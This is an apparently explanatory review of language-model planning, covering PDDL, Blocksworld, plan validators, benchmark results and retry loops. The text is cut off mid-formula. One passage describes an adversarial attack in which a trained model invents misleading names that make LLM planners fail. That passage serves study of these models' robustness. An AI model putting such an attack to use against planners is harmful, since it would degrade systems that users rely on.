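# Language-model planning with an external checker compared with one-shot prompting: reliability, token cost and latency

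## Planning tasks, checkers and the ways to combine them with a language model

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. Planning problems arise in robotics, delivery and spaceflight. For decades, researchers have mainly used search programs to solve them, working from an exact description of what each action requires and what it changes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can instead write a plan as text from a user's description of the task in ordinary words or formal notation.

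A plan produced this way can read well but contain a step that nobody could carry out. Many systems therefore combine the model with a conventional program that tests the plan, tests each action, measures how far a result is from its target, or does the search itself. These combinations differ in how often they yield a usable plan, how much text the model processes and how long the user waits. Comparing them requires an exact definition of a valid plan, which the planning field had long before language models existed.

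### States, actions and valid plans

A state is a description of the world at one moment, complete as far as the task requires. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition of a planning task, which has five parts:

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The task starts in state s₀, and G is the set of goal states. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and gives the next state, γ(s, a) = s′. It is a partial function, so it is undefined for some pairs of states and actions. An action is legal, or "applicable", in a state exactly when γ is defined for that pair. The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* define the function in the same way and add an optional cost for each action.

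A plan is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. Starting from s₀, each action produces the next state, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). The plan is executable if every action is legal in the state where it is taken, and valid if it is executable and the last state s_T belongs to G. A plan can therefore fail in two ways. It can contain an illegal action, in which case γ gives no next state and the rest of the plan is undefined, or it can contain only legal actions but end outside G. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that an evaluation that looks only at the final state will miss some failures of the first kind, because a run can reach the goal after an illegal step.

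Nobody writes γ out as a table, because the number of states grows far too fast. Ten wooden blocks can stand in about 59 million different arrangements of towers. Planners instead represent a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and treat any fact missing from the set as false. Each action then has a precondition, which says what must be true beforehand, and an effect, which lists the facts to delete and the facts to add:

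γ(s, a) = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a), if the precondition of a holds in s; otherwise γ(s, a) has no value.

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) states the rule in this order, with deletion first. The order matters only when the same fact is on both lists, in which case it ends up true.

### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is the most familiar test problem in planning, and many studies of language models use it. A robot arm moves blocks that stand on a table or on each other. The arm has four actions and can hold one block at a time. A block is clear when nothing stands on it and the arm is not holding it.

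| Action | Precondition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | The arm holds x; x is no longer clear or on the table |
| Put down x | The arm holds x | x is clear and on the table; the arm is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the arm is empty | The arm holds x; y becomes clear; x is no longer clear or on y |
| Stack x on y | The arm holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; the arm is empty; y is no longer clear |

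In an example with three blocks, C starts on A, while A and B start on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

```
 start        goal

               A
  C            B
  A  B         C
```

Six actions solve it:

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Arm holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Arm holds B; A and C on the table |
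| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | Arm holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B on C |

No shorter plan exists because all three blocks have to move, and each move takes two actions. A and B have to move to reach their final places, and C has to come off A before the arm can lift A.

A plan that opens with "pick up A" is invalid whatever comes after it, because that action is illegal. A is on the table and the arm is empty, so two of the three conditions hold, but the third fails because C is on A.

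The arm could instead start by picking up B and stacking it on C. Both actions are legal, and they achieve half of the goal. But C is still on A, so A now has two blocks above it, and A has to end up on top. The arm has to take B off C, put it down, move C to the table and then build the tower as before. This takes at least eight more actions, for a total of ten instead of six. If the arm starts with the other half of the goal, by clearing A and immediately stacking it on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. The two parts of the goal interact, so a planner cannot simply finish one and then start the other. Researchers have used the puzzle to illustrate this since the early 1970s.

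### The same task in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, is the standard notation for such tasks. A specification has two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain. The domain file gives the kinds of facts and the available actions, and the task file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is one action from a Blocksworld domain file, followed by the core of the task file for the three blocks:

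```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (arm-empty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?b)
                     (not (on-table ?b))
                     (not (clear ?b))
                     (not (arm-empty))))

(:init (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

The symbol `?b` stands for any block, and `not` inside an effect marks a fact to delete. "Pick up A" fails because the initial state does not contain `(clear A)`. The goal contains only two facts and does not specify whether C is on the table, though in this task C has nowhere else to be.

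One domain file works for every Blocksworld task, from three blocks to several hundred. Extensions of PDDL cover actions that take time and numbers such as a server's free capacity, but tools differ in how much of the language they support.

### Validators, simulators and planners

Three kinds of program can read these files, and they do quite different jobs.

A plan validator decides whether a finished plan is valid for a given domain and task. It starts from the initial facts and goes through the plan once. At each action, it checks the precondition, then deletes and adds facts. After the last action, it checks the goal. The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). Its developers first wrote it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

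In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose mode identifies the failed actions, and a further mode works out which facts would have to change for the failed precondition to hold. For the plan that opens with "pick up A", this last mode would advise making `(clear A)` true but would not mention unstacking C. Howey and colleagues state that the advice covers conditions, not the actions that might achieve them, and that finding those actions is in the worst case as hard as planning itself. They wrote the advice for human planners on a space project, but a program can also paste this sort of text into the next prompt for a language model.

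A step simulator applies the same rule to one action at a time. It keeps track of the current state, rejects an illegal action or carries out a legal one, and returns the result. Given "pick up B" in the example, it would return a state in which the arm holds B. Given "stack B on C" next, it would report that the action succeeded and that the goal does not yet hold, but not that the position had become worse. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of this kind for language models, PyPDDLEngine, and describe it in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*.

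A plan validator can also serve as a simulator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used the validator VAL this way. For each proposed action, their program appends it to the actions taken so far, validates the extended sequence and reads the new state from VAL's output. Their benchmark ends the run after an illegal action, because such an action could be unsafe or physically impossible in a deployed system. A simulator can instead return an error and let the model try another action.

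A classical planner takes the domain and the task and searches for a plan itself, without needing a proposed one. In the three-block start state, only two of the eighteen possible actions are legal: unstack C from A, and pick up B. Breadth-first search tries both, then every legal action after those, and so on, level by level, so the first plan it finds is always a shortest one. The three-block task has only 22 states, counting those in which the arm holds a block, so the search finishes immediately. For large tasks, planners use heuristics, which estimate how far each state is from the goal, to search promising states first.

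Fast Downward is the classical planner most often used alongside language models. Göbel and colleagues ran it in two configurations. One stops at the first plan it finds, and the other keeps looking for shorter plans until time runs out. Neither is guaranteed to find the shortest plan. Researchers call this satisficing planning because any valid plan is acceptable, whereas optimal planning requires a plan of minimum length or cost.

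### Soundness and completeness

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan. Completeness assumes enough time and memory, so a complete planner with a three-minute limit may still fail to find a plan that exists.

Corrêa and colleagues note that a language model on its own is neither sound nor complete. Adding a sound checker and discarding whatever it rejects makes the system sound, but not complete. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo, a scheme in which a model proposes plans and outside checkers criticise them. The paper explains that soundness comes from the checkers, while completeness depends on the model's ability to come up with the right candidate. A validator also cannot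 establish that a task has no solution. It can reject a thousand plans for building A on B on A without showing that the tower is impossible, whereas a complete planner can show this by exhausting the reachable states.

Soundness is always relative to the formal model. Suppose the precondition of pick-up omits `(clear ?b)`. The three-block task then has a four-action solution: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A from underneath the other two, and stack it on B. In the final state, A is on B, B is on C and C is on A, which is physically impossible. A sound planner could still return this plan, and a sound validator would accept it, because the plan is valid in the faulty model.

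The checker may also contain programming errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse two facts whose object names form the same string when joined, so that a fact about the objects O and AOB satisfied a precondition about OA and OB. They used this error to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. In other cases VAL rejected valid plans or crashed. Their own validator comes with a machine-checked proof that it follows the written definition of a valid plan, although the proof does not cover the code that reads the PDDL files. Apart from the crashes, VAL's errors did not appear on the competition tasks in the comparison, so they are no reason to distrust it on a benchmark like Blocksworld. In practice, an error in the domain file is a greater risk than an error in the validator, particularly when a language model wrote the file.

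### Tokens, context and reasoning tokens

Language models read and write tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Providers usually charge separately for input and output tokens. The context is the text available to the model in a given call: the instructions, the task, and any earlier attempts and checker messages that the calling program includes. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so a loop must resend the earlier exchange each time, and the context grows with every round.

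Many recent models also produce reasoning tokens, intermediate working that precedes the answer. These take time and cost money like other output, and their number is limited. The limit was 65,536 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the Google models that Corrêa and colleagues tested. A model may well try out and correct a plan in this working, but no outside program takes part, so the request is still a single unchecked prompt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues likewise count a system as an "offline" planner, however many times it calls the model, as long as it receives nothing from its environment beyond the task description.

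### Six arrangements

The main ways of using a language model for planning differ in what proposes the plan, what checks it, when the check happens and what feedback the model gets.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who checks | When | What comes back to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-shot prompting | The model, a whole plan | Nobody | Never | Nothing |
| Resampling | The model, a whole plan each time | A validator | After each plan | The original prompt again, with no complaint |
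| Feedback prompting | The model, a whole plan each time | A validator | After each plan | The complaint, with the request to try again |
| Step-wise checking | The model, one action at a time | A step simulator | Before each action takes effect | An error, or the result of the action |
| Solver with a model-written formalisation | The model writes the PDDL; a planner finds the plan | The planner, relative to that PDDL | After the model has written the PDDL | Nothing, or error messages for a rewrite |
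| Calibration loop | The model, a setting or design | A measurement | After each trial run | The size of the error |

Published names for these arrangements are unreliable. In the results of Kambhampati and colleagues, "one-shot" means that the prompt contained one worked example, and "zero-shot" means that it contained none. A typical one-shot prompt in this sense, from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), gives the Blocksworld domain in PDDL, one example task with its plan, and then the task to solve. In the table above, "one-shot prompting" means that the model gets one attempt, and the prompt may contain any number of examples.

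Resampling is easy to mistake for one-shot prompting. Göbel and colleagues compare their simulator with what they call direct planning, in which the model writes a complete plan in response to a single prompt. If that plan fails validation, their program clears the context and prompts the model again until a plan passes or 180 seconds have elapsed. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, slightly above zero so that the attempts would differ. Because this baseline uses a validator and repeated attempts, a reader who took it for a single unchecked answer would overrate one-shot prompting and underrate the value of checking.

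Corrêa and colleagues use an approach between these two. They request one plan per task, check it with VAL and discard it if it fails. This solves the same number of tasks as one-shot prompting, because VAL doesn't change the plan. The check still makes a considerable difference to users, who get no plan when it fails instead of a wrong plan that looks like any other.

Feedback prompts also vary in detail. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish a bare "try again", a message with one error, and a message with all the errors. On the three-block task, a bare "try again" would barely differ from resampling, except that the rejected plan may remain in the context. The model could learn from either of the other messages that A was not clear at step 1. With step-wise checking, it would learn this before writing step 2.

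In the solver arrangement, the model formalises the task, writing it in a notation the solver can read, and the solver finds the plan. Saraiva and Kirste (2026) describe this division of labour and note that producing a full specification in one go has proved brittle, so they have the model build it step by step through tool calls. In *Zero-Shot Iterative Formalization* (2025), the model writes both PDDL files from what it observes in a simulated environment. A solver computes the plan, the simulator executes it, and the model revises the PDDL if errors occur. The feedback in such a system concerns the task description, which is where the model's mistakes now occur.

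The calibration loop suits tasks in which the answer is a quantity and there may be no preconditions to violate. Suppose a model proposes oven settings and a trial run ends four degrees above the target. The next prompt includes that figure, which gives the direction and size of the error, as a bare rejection would not. FunSearch, which Kambhampati and colleagues consider related to their own scheme, is similar in that a language model guesses solutions and an external program evaluates them. A calibration loop has no natural equivalent of a valid plan, so somebody has to choose the error tolerance at which it stops.

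## How often a single prompt gives a valid plan

The simplest method is to ask the model for the whole plan once and use whatever comes back. In 2023, GPT-4 failed this way on most puzzles with three to five blocks. By 2026, the best model in a much harder test gave valid plans for about two thirds of the tasks, roughly as many as the best classical planners solved. Whether a single prompt is reliable enough depends on the kind of task, its size and, for many models, the names of the objects and actions. Unless otherwise noted, the success rates in this section are for one attempt per task with no feedback. They exclude the "direct planning" results of Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, whose program retries after a failed check.

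### How small error rates compound

One illegal action anywhere makes a plan invalid. Suppose that a model gets each action right with probability q, regardless of what came before. A plan of n actions is then valid with probability

P(valid) = qⁿ

| Chance that one action is right (q) | 6 actions | 16 actions | 40 actions | 200 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 53% | 19% | 1.5% | almost 0 |
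| 0.99 | 94% | 85% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 82% |

A model that gets 99 actions in 100 right would nearly always solve the three-block task, which takes six actions. It would fail on a third of 40-action plans and on most 200-action plans. To succeed 90% of the time at 200 actions, it could make only about one mistake in every 1,900 actions.

The formula crudely assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Some wrong actions do no lasting harm. For example, in the three-block task, an arm that starts by picking up B can put it back down and still reach the goal with two extra actions. Long plans are often repetitive, so a model that gets the routine right may produce hundreds of correct actions in a row, while a model that misinterprets the task tends to go wrong immediately.

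In the latest version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) gave eight recent models five sets of 100 tasks, each in four prompt formats, and used VAL to find the first illegal action in each invalid plan. The first action was already illegal in 58.3% of the invalid plans, or 38.9% of all plans. About a third of all plans were valid. If the models had made errors at the first-action rate at every step, q would be 0.61, and only about one plan in a hundred would have got through nine actions without an error. Nine actions is roughly the average length of the shortest solutions. Failures were instead concentrated in certain combinations of model, prompt and task.

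### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Most of the early results come from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). The benchmark generates random tasks in PDDL, uses templates to turn them into English, and parses the model's answer back into PDDL for a validator to check. If the parser cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. The benchmark has eight kinds of question, including writing a plan, checking whether a given plan works, and replanning after an unexpected change.

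Researchers have most often rerun a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved 210 of them from an English description without a worked example. The researchers then changed the names, so that "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the hand being empty became "harmony". The prompt still gave every precondition and effect, so the tasks were equivalent for a classical planner. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 renamed tasks, and none when the names were random strings.

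This version with misleading words, Mystery Blocksworld, became the standard evidence that language models recall familiar solutions instead of working them out. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned for planning, but not trained on the renamed domain, produced no valid or even executable plans for it. The model tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with the actions of ordinary Blocksworld.

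Larger models still did much worse on the renamed tasks than on the ordinary ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, by September 2024, the best conventional model on the 600 ordinary tasks, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them, while no conventional model reached 5% on the renamed ones. Adding a translation of the strange names to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on the renamed tasks to only 10%.

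The same paper reports the first PlanBench test of a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, 52.8% of the Mystery tasks and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop, from 94% to 52%, in Logistics, a package-delivery domain.

o1-preview also did much worse on larger tasks. It solved 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 actions. This drop is steeper than the formula qⁿ predicts. The small tasks need 2 to 16 actions. Even if they had all needed only two, o1-preview's 97.8% success rate on them would imply a q of 0.989, and so 64% success at 40 actions. The error rate per action must therefore have risen with task size. One possible reason is that the preview version seemed to have a cap on its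 reasoning tokens, which Valmeekam and colleagues suspected of lowering its scores. Whatever the reason, a success rate measured on small tasks is a poor guide to performance on large ones.

The improvement with o1-preview raised the cost of running 100 tasks to $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.65 for GPT-4o. o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld task and 111 seconds on one with random strings. Fast Downward solved every task in the 600-task sets, averaging about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer.

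Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 of the small tasks impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full, necessarily invalid plan for the other 54. With random names, it correctly labelled only 16% of the impossible tasks and also labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Someone relying on a single prompt would therefore have had trouble telling whether a plan was valid or whether a task labelled impossible really was.

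Goebel and Zips ran a broader test in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), giving nine models 93 tasks from past planning competitions. The two best, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in thinking mode, each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward solved 97.9% with a ten-minute limit. The two models' results depended heavily on the domain. Both solved every Blocksworld and elevator task, but in Barman, where a robot mixes drinks and must track which glasses are clean, o1 solved 28.6% and Claude 7.1%. Claude's Barman plans averaged 100 actions, of which about the first 21 were legal. In Tidybot, a household-tidying domain, each model solved one task of 19. The competition tasks dated from 2000 to 2014, so they may have been in the models' training data, and Goebel and Zips suspected this of the elevator tasks.

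### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues designed their evaluation to avoid this problem. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, using the competition's ranges of task size. Some tasks are far larger than any in PlanBench. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and the longest plan a planner found for one has 1,194 actions.

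Each model received the PDDL files for the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The researchers repeated a request only after a network or rate-limit error, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included LAMA, a common baseline in such studies, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track.

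To test the effect of names, the researchers also replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. This makes no difference to the classical planners.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | 28 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 18 | 23 |
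| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 34 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 15 | 30 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 33 | 33 |
| Total of 360 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 | 204 | 234 |

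With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 57%. Of the earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 also found a valid plan of 1,729 actions for one Miconic task. The formula gives a 50% chance of success at that length only if q is about 0.9996.

Gemini solved eleven more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a small lead given only one attempt per task. The lead disappears if we take the best of the three classical planners in each domain, which gives 253 solved tasks (the third planner, DecStar, solved 227 overall). Running all three on every task would solve at least that many. The planners need only one processor core and usually finish within seconds when they succeed, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

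For a particular application, the differences between domains matter more than the totals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, while LAMA solved a third of them. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 tasks and neither model solved more than 16. The models also trailed LAMA in Sokoban, where boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless move can make the goal unreachable. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where the pattern of actions is repetitive. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from scratch, which takes more actions than necessary but needs little foresight.

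Plan length alone does not explain these results. GPT-5 solved 35 tasks in Miconic, where plans can exceed 1,000 actions, but only 10 of the 45 in Floortile, where the longest plan that LAMA found has 62 actions.

### GPT-5.2 and the models of late 2026

A later comparison appears to favour language models much more strongly. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two classical planners up to 300 seconds for each of 48 Blocksworld tasks and 48 Grippers tasks. In Grippers, a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms.

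| Planner | Blocksworld, solved of 48 | Grippers, solved of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 48 |
| OPTIC | 22 | 31 |
| Fast Downward | 13 | 7 |

GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds per task in both domains. Its perfect score is evidence that a single prompt can be dependable on some large tasks, but not that language models are generally faster or more reliable. Fan and colleagues deliberately picked instances that would strain the classical planners, and a simple routine works well in both domains. Fast Downward's average time of 218 seconds in Blocksworld counts each of its 35 failures as 300 seconds. Those failures alone are enough to produce the average, which suggests that Fast Downward solved the other 13 tasks almost at once.

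In the same study, the much smaller GPT-5 Nano attempted tasks with added safety rules, such as a required order for stacking blocks. It solved 94% of the tasks in Grippers but only 18% in Blocksworld and 20% in Ferry, where a boat carries cars. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, solved at least 88% in all four domains after Fan and colleagues trained it on them. Without that training, it solved at most 2%.

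There is little evidence on newer models. Armony and colleagues collected plans between June and September 2026 from models that included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They give results by model for Satellite, a domain about pointing and calibrating instruments in orbit, where each of these three had a success rate of 39%. No comparable test of Claude Fable or Gemini 4 seems to exist.

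The 39% is an average over four kinds of prompt. Across all eight models in the study, 57% of the Satellite plans were valid when the prompt used PDDL, but only 3% when it described the task in English without an example. The year before, Goebel and Zips had found that 85% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's plans were valid on 20 Satellite tasks in PDDL, so the lower figure for newer models is probably due more to the prompts and tasks than to any loss of ability.

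Armony and colleagues also excluded 5,479 of 16,000 runs, about a third, because they timed out, gave no output or gave output that the parser could not read. Counting these runs as failures would lower the overall success rate from about 33% to about 22%. Some of them may have contained a good plan in an unexpected format, but a program that needed the plan could not have used it.

### Recall of familiar domains or general planning ability

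A model could score highly because it learned solutions to well-known puzzles from its training text, or because it can work out plans from the stated rules. If the scores reflect recall, they will not carry over to tasks that are not well-known puzzles.

The main test of whether a model relies on familiar names is to replace them, and it works best when the tasks are otherwise identical. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the action and predicate names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last figures overlap slightly. Renaming did not change any task's shortest solution,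 so harder planning problems cannot explain the decline. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions as more names were replaced.

In the larger test by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini compensated partly by reasoning for longer, and sometimes used all its allowed reasoning tokens. Earlier models had solved almost no tasks with random names.

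Gemini's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The disguise lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recall explained its success, the drop should have been smaller in the domains it recognised. The equal drop is good evidence that recall is not the whole explanation, but it is not conclusive, because a model can draw on familiar patterns without naming their source, and all eight domains were public before the test.

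Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the names that would cause the most failures instead of using random ones. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies, rewarding it when a target model failed to reach the goal and when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones. A solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. The table gives the success rates for a single prompt on Blocksworld and on two simple grid-world tasks, unlocking a door and walking to an object.

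| Model and task | Original names | Random words | Names from the trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, go to an object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, unlock a door | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, go to an object | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

These tasks are easy, and random words did fairly little damage to performance on the "go to an object" task, so a test with random names can miss a serious weakness. But an ordinary user will not choose names this harmful by accident, and for o4-mini on Blocksworld the trained attacker did little more damage than random words. Obadinma and Zhu did not test GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that cope best with random strings, so it is unclear whether those models would also withstand such an attack.

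They then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the strange names meant. It recovered most of the meanings, including those from vocabularies it had failed to plan with, and it planned well once the task was rewritten in the recovered words. The model could do each step separately but often failed when it had to do both at once. This suggests that translating part numbers or internal codes into descriptive names before asking for a plan is a simple precaution for tasks full of them.

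Planning ability may also have more than one component. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed the answers of open models with up to 27 billion parameters to 1,040 questions about planning tasks. They compared statistical models of the answers, and the one they preferred gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

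P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability mainly concerns single steps, such as whether an action is legal and what it changes. The second concerns whether a state can be reached and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. The two-ability model predicts unseen answers only slightly better than a one-ability model (86.1% accuracy against 84.7%). The study did not include frontier models, but its result fits their weak scores in Sokoban, where a sequence of legal pushes can leave a box stuck against a wall.

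## Checking a finished plan and asking again

The simplest way to use a validator is to have the model write a whole plan, run the validator on it, and ask the model again if the plan fails. In 2024, this raised the share of long Blocksworld tasks that o1-preview solved from 24% to 98%. Most of the evidence on planning tasks dates from 2024 or earlier. Newer tests, mainly on other kinds of problem, suggest that much of the benefit comes from the extra attempts rather than from telling the model what went wrong.

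### The loop and LLM-Modulo

The procedure needs a model, a checker and a limit K on the number of attempts.

```
context = task description
repeat up to K times:
    plan = model(context)
    if checker accepts plan: return plan
    resampling:          leave context unchanged
    feedback prompting:  add plan and complaint to context
return "no plan found"
```

With a sound checker, every plan that the loop returns is valid, but the loop may run out of attempts without returning a plan. The same loop can repair a PDDL file that a model has written, using a parser's error message as feedback.

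Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, which uses several critics instead of a single checker. Hard critics test requirements that a plan must meet, such as legal actions, consistent times and sufficient resources. VAL can do this for PDDL tasks. Soft critics assess style or preferences and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into one prompt, and the system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it. The guarantee therefore covers only requirements that have a hard critic. For example, without a budget critic, an accepted itinerary may cost too much.

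Kambhampati and colleagues have people help write the domain model and clarify the task, but deliberately keep them out of the retries. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares retries prompted by a person to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. A person who knows the answer and keeps objecting until it appears is doing the checking, and may also be giving hints. Anyone judging such a system needs to know who confirmed that the final answer was correct and whether the repeated prompts added knowledge about the problem.

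### What repeated attempts can gain

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(solved within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.4, at least one of three attempts succeeds 78% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 99.4%. Real gains are usually much smaller, because p differs from task to task. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.8 and the other half have p = 0.02.

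| Tasks | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy half, p = 0.8 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Hard half, p = 0.02 | 2% | 18% |
| All tasks | 41% | 59% |
| All tasks, if each had p = 0.41 | 41% | 99.5% |

Easy tasks need few retries, and hard ones hardly benefit from them. A hard task would need 114 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Putting the average p into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate of independent attempts, because the curve (1 − p)ᵏ bends upwards.

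Each rejection also makes it more likely that the task is hard. In this example, a task that has failed twice is 96% likely to be a hard one, and a third attempt has only about a 5% chance of succeeding. This is a reason to set a low limit on attempts and then try something else.

An early planning experiment shows the same pattern. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld tasks, resampling until VAL accepted a plan. GPT-4 solved 40% at the first attempt. If every attempt at every task had that same chance of success, it would be expected to solve 99.95% within 15 attempts, but it solved 68% within 15 and 72% within 25. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar gap in mathematics, where the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers 27% of attempts correctly on average. If all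 128 problems were equally hard, ten attempts would be expected to solve 96% of them. Using the success rate measured for each problem lowers that estimate to 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and a later derivation explain how slow the gain becomes. For any single task, the chance of still having no solution falls exponentially with k, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out. The average over many tasks falls more slowly when some have success rates close to zero. If the density of tasks near p = 0 has the form c·p^(α−1), then *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that for large k

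unsolved share ≈ c·Γ(α)·k^(−α)

where c and α are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function, so that c·Γ(α) is a fixed number. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

### When the checker accepts bad plans

Retrying has a further cost if the checker is unsound. Suppose that it accepts every valid plan but also a fraction f of the invalid ones. An attempt then produces an accepted valid plan with probability p and an accepted invalid plan with probability f(1 − p), so

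share of first acceptances that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

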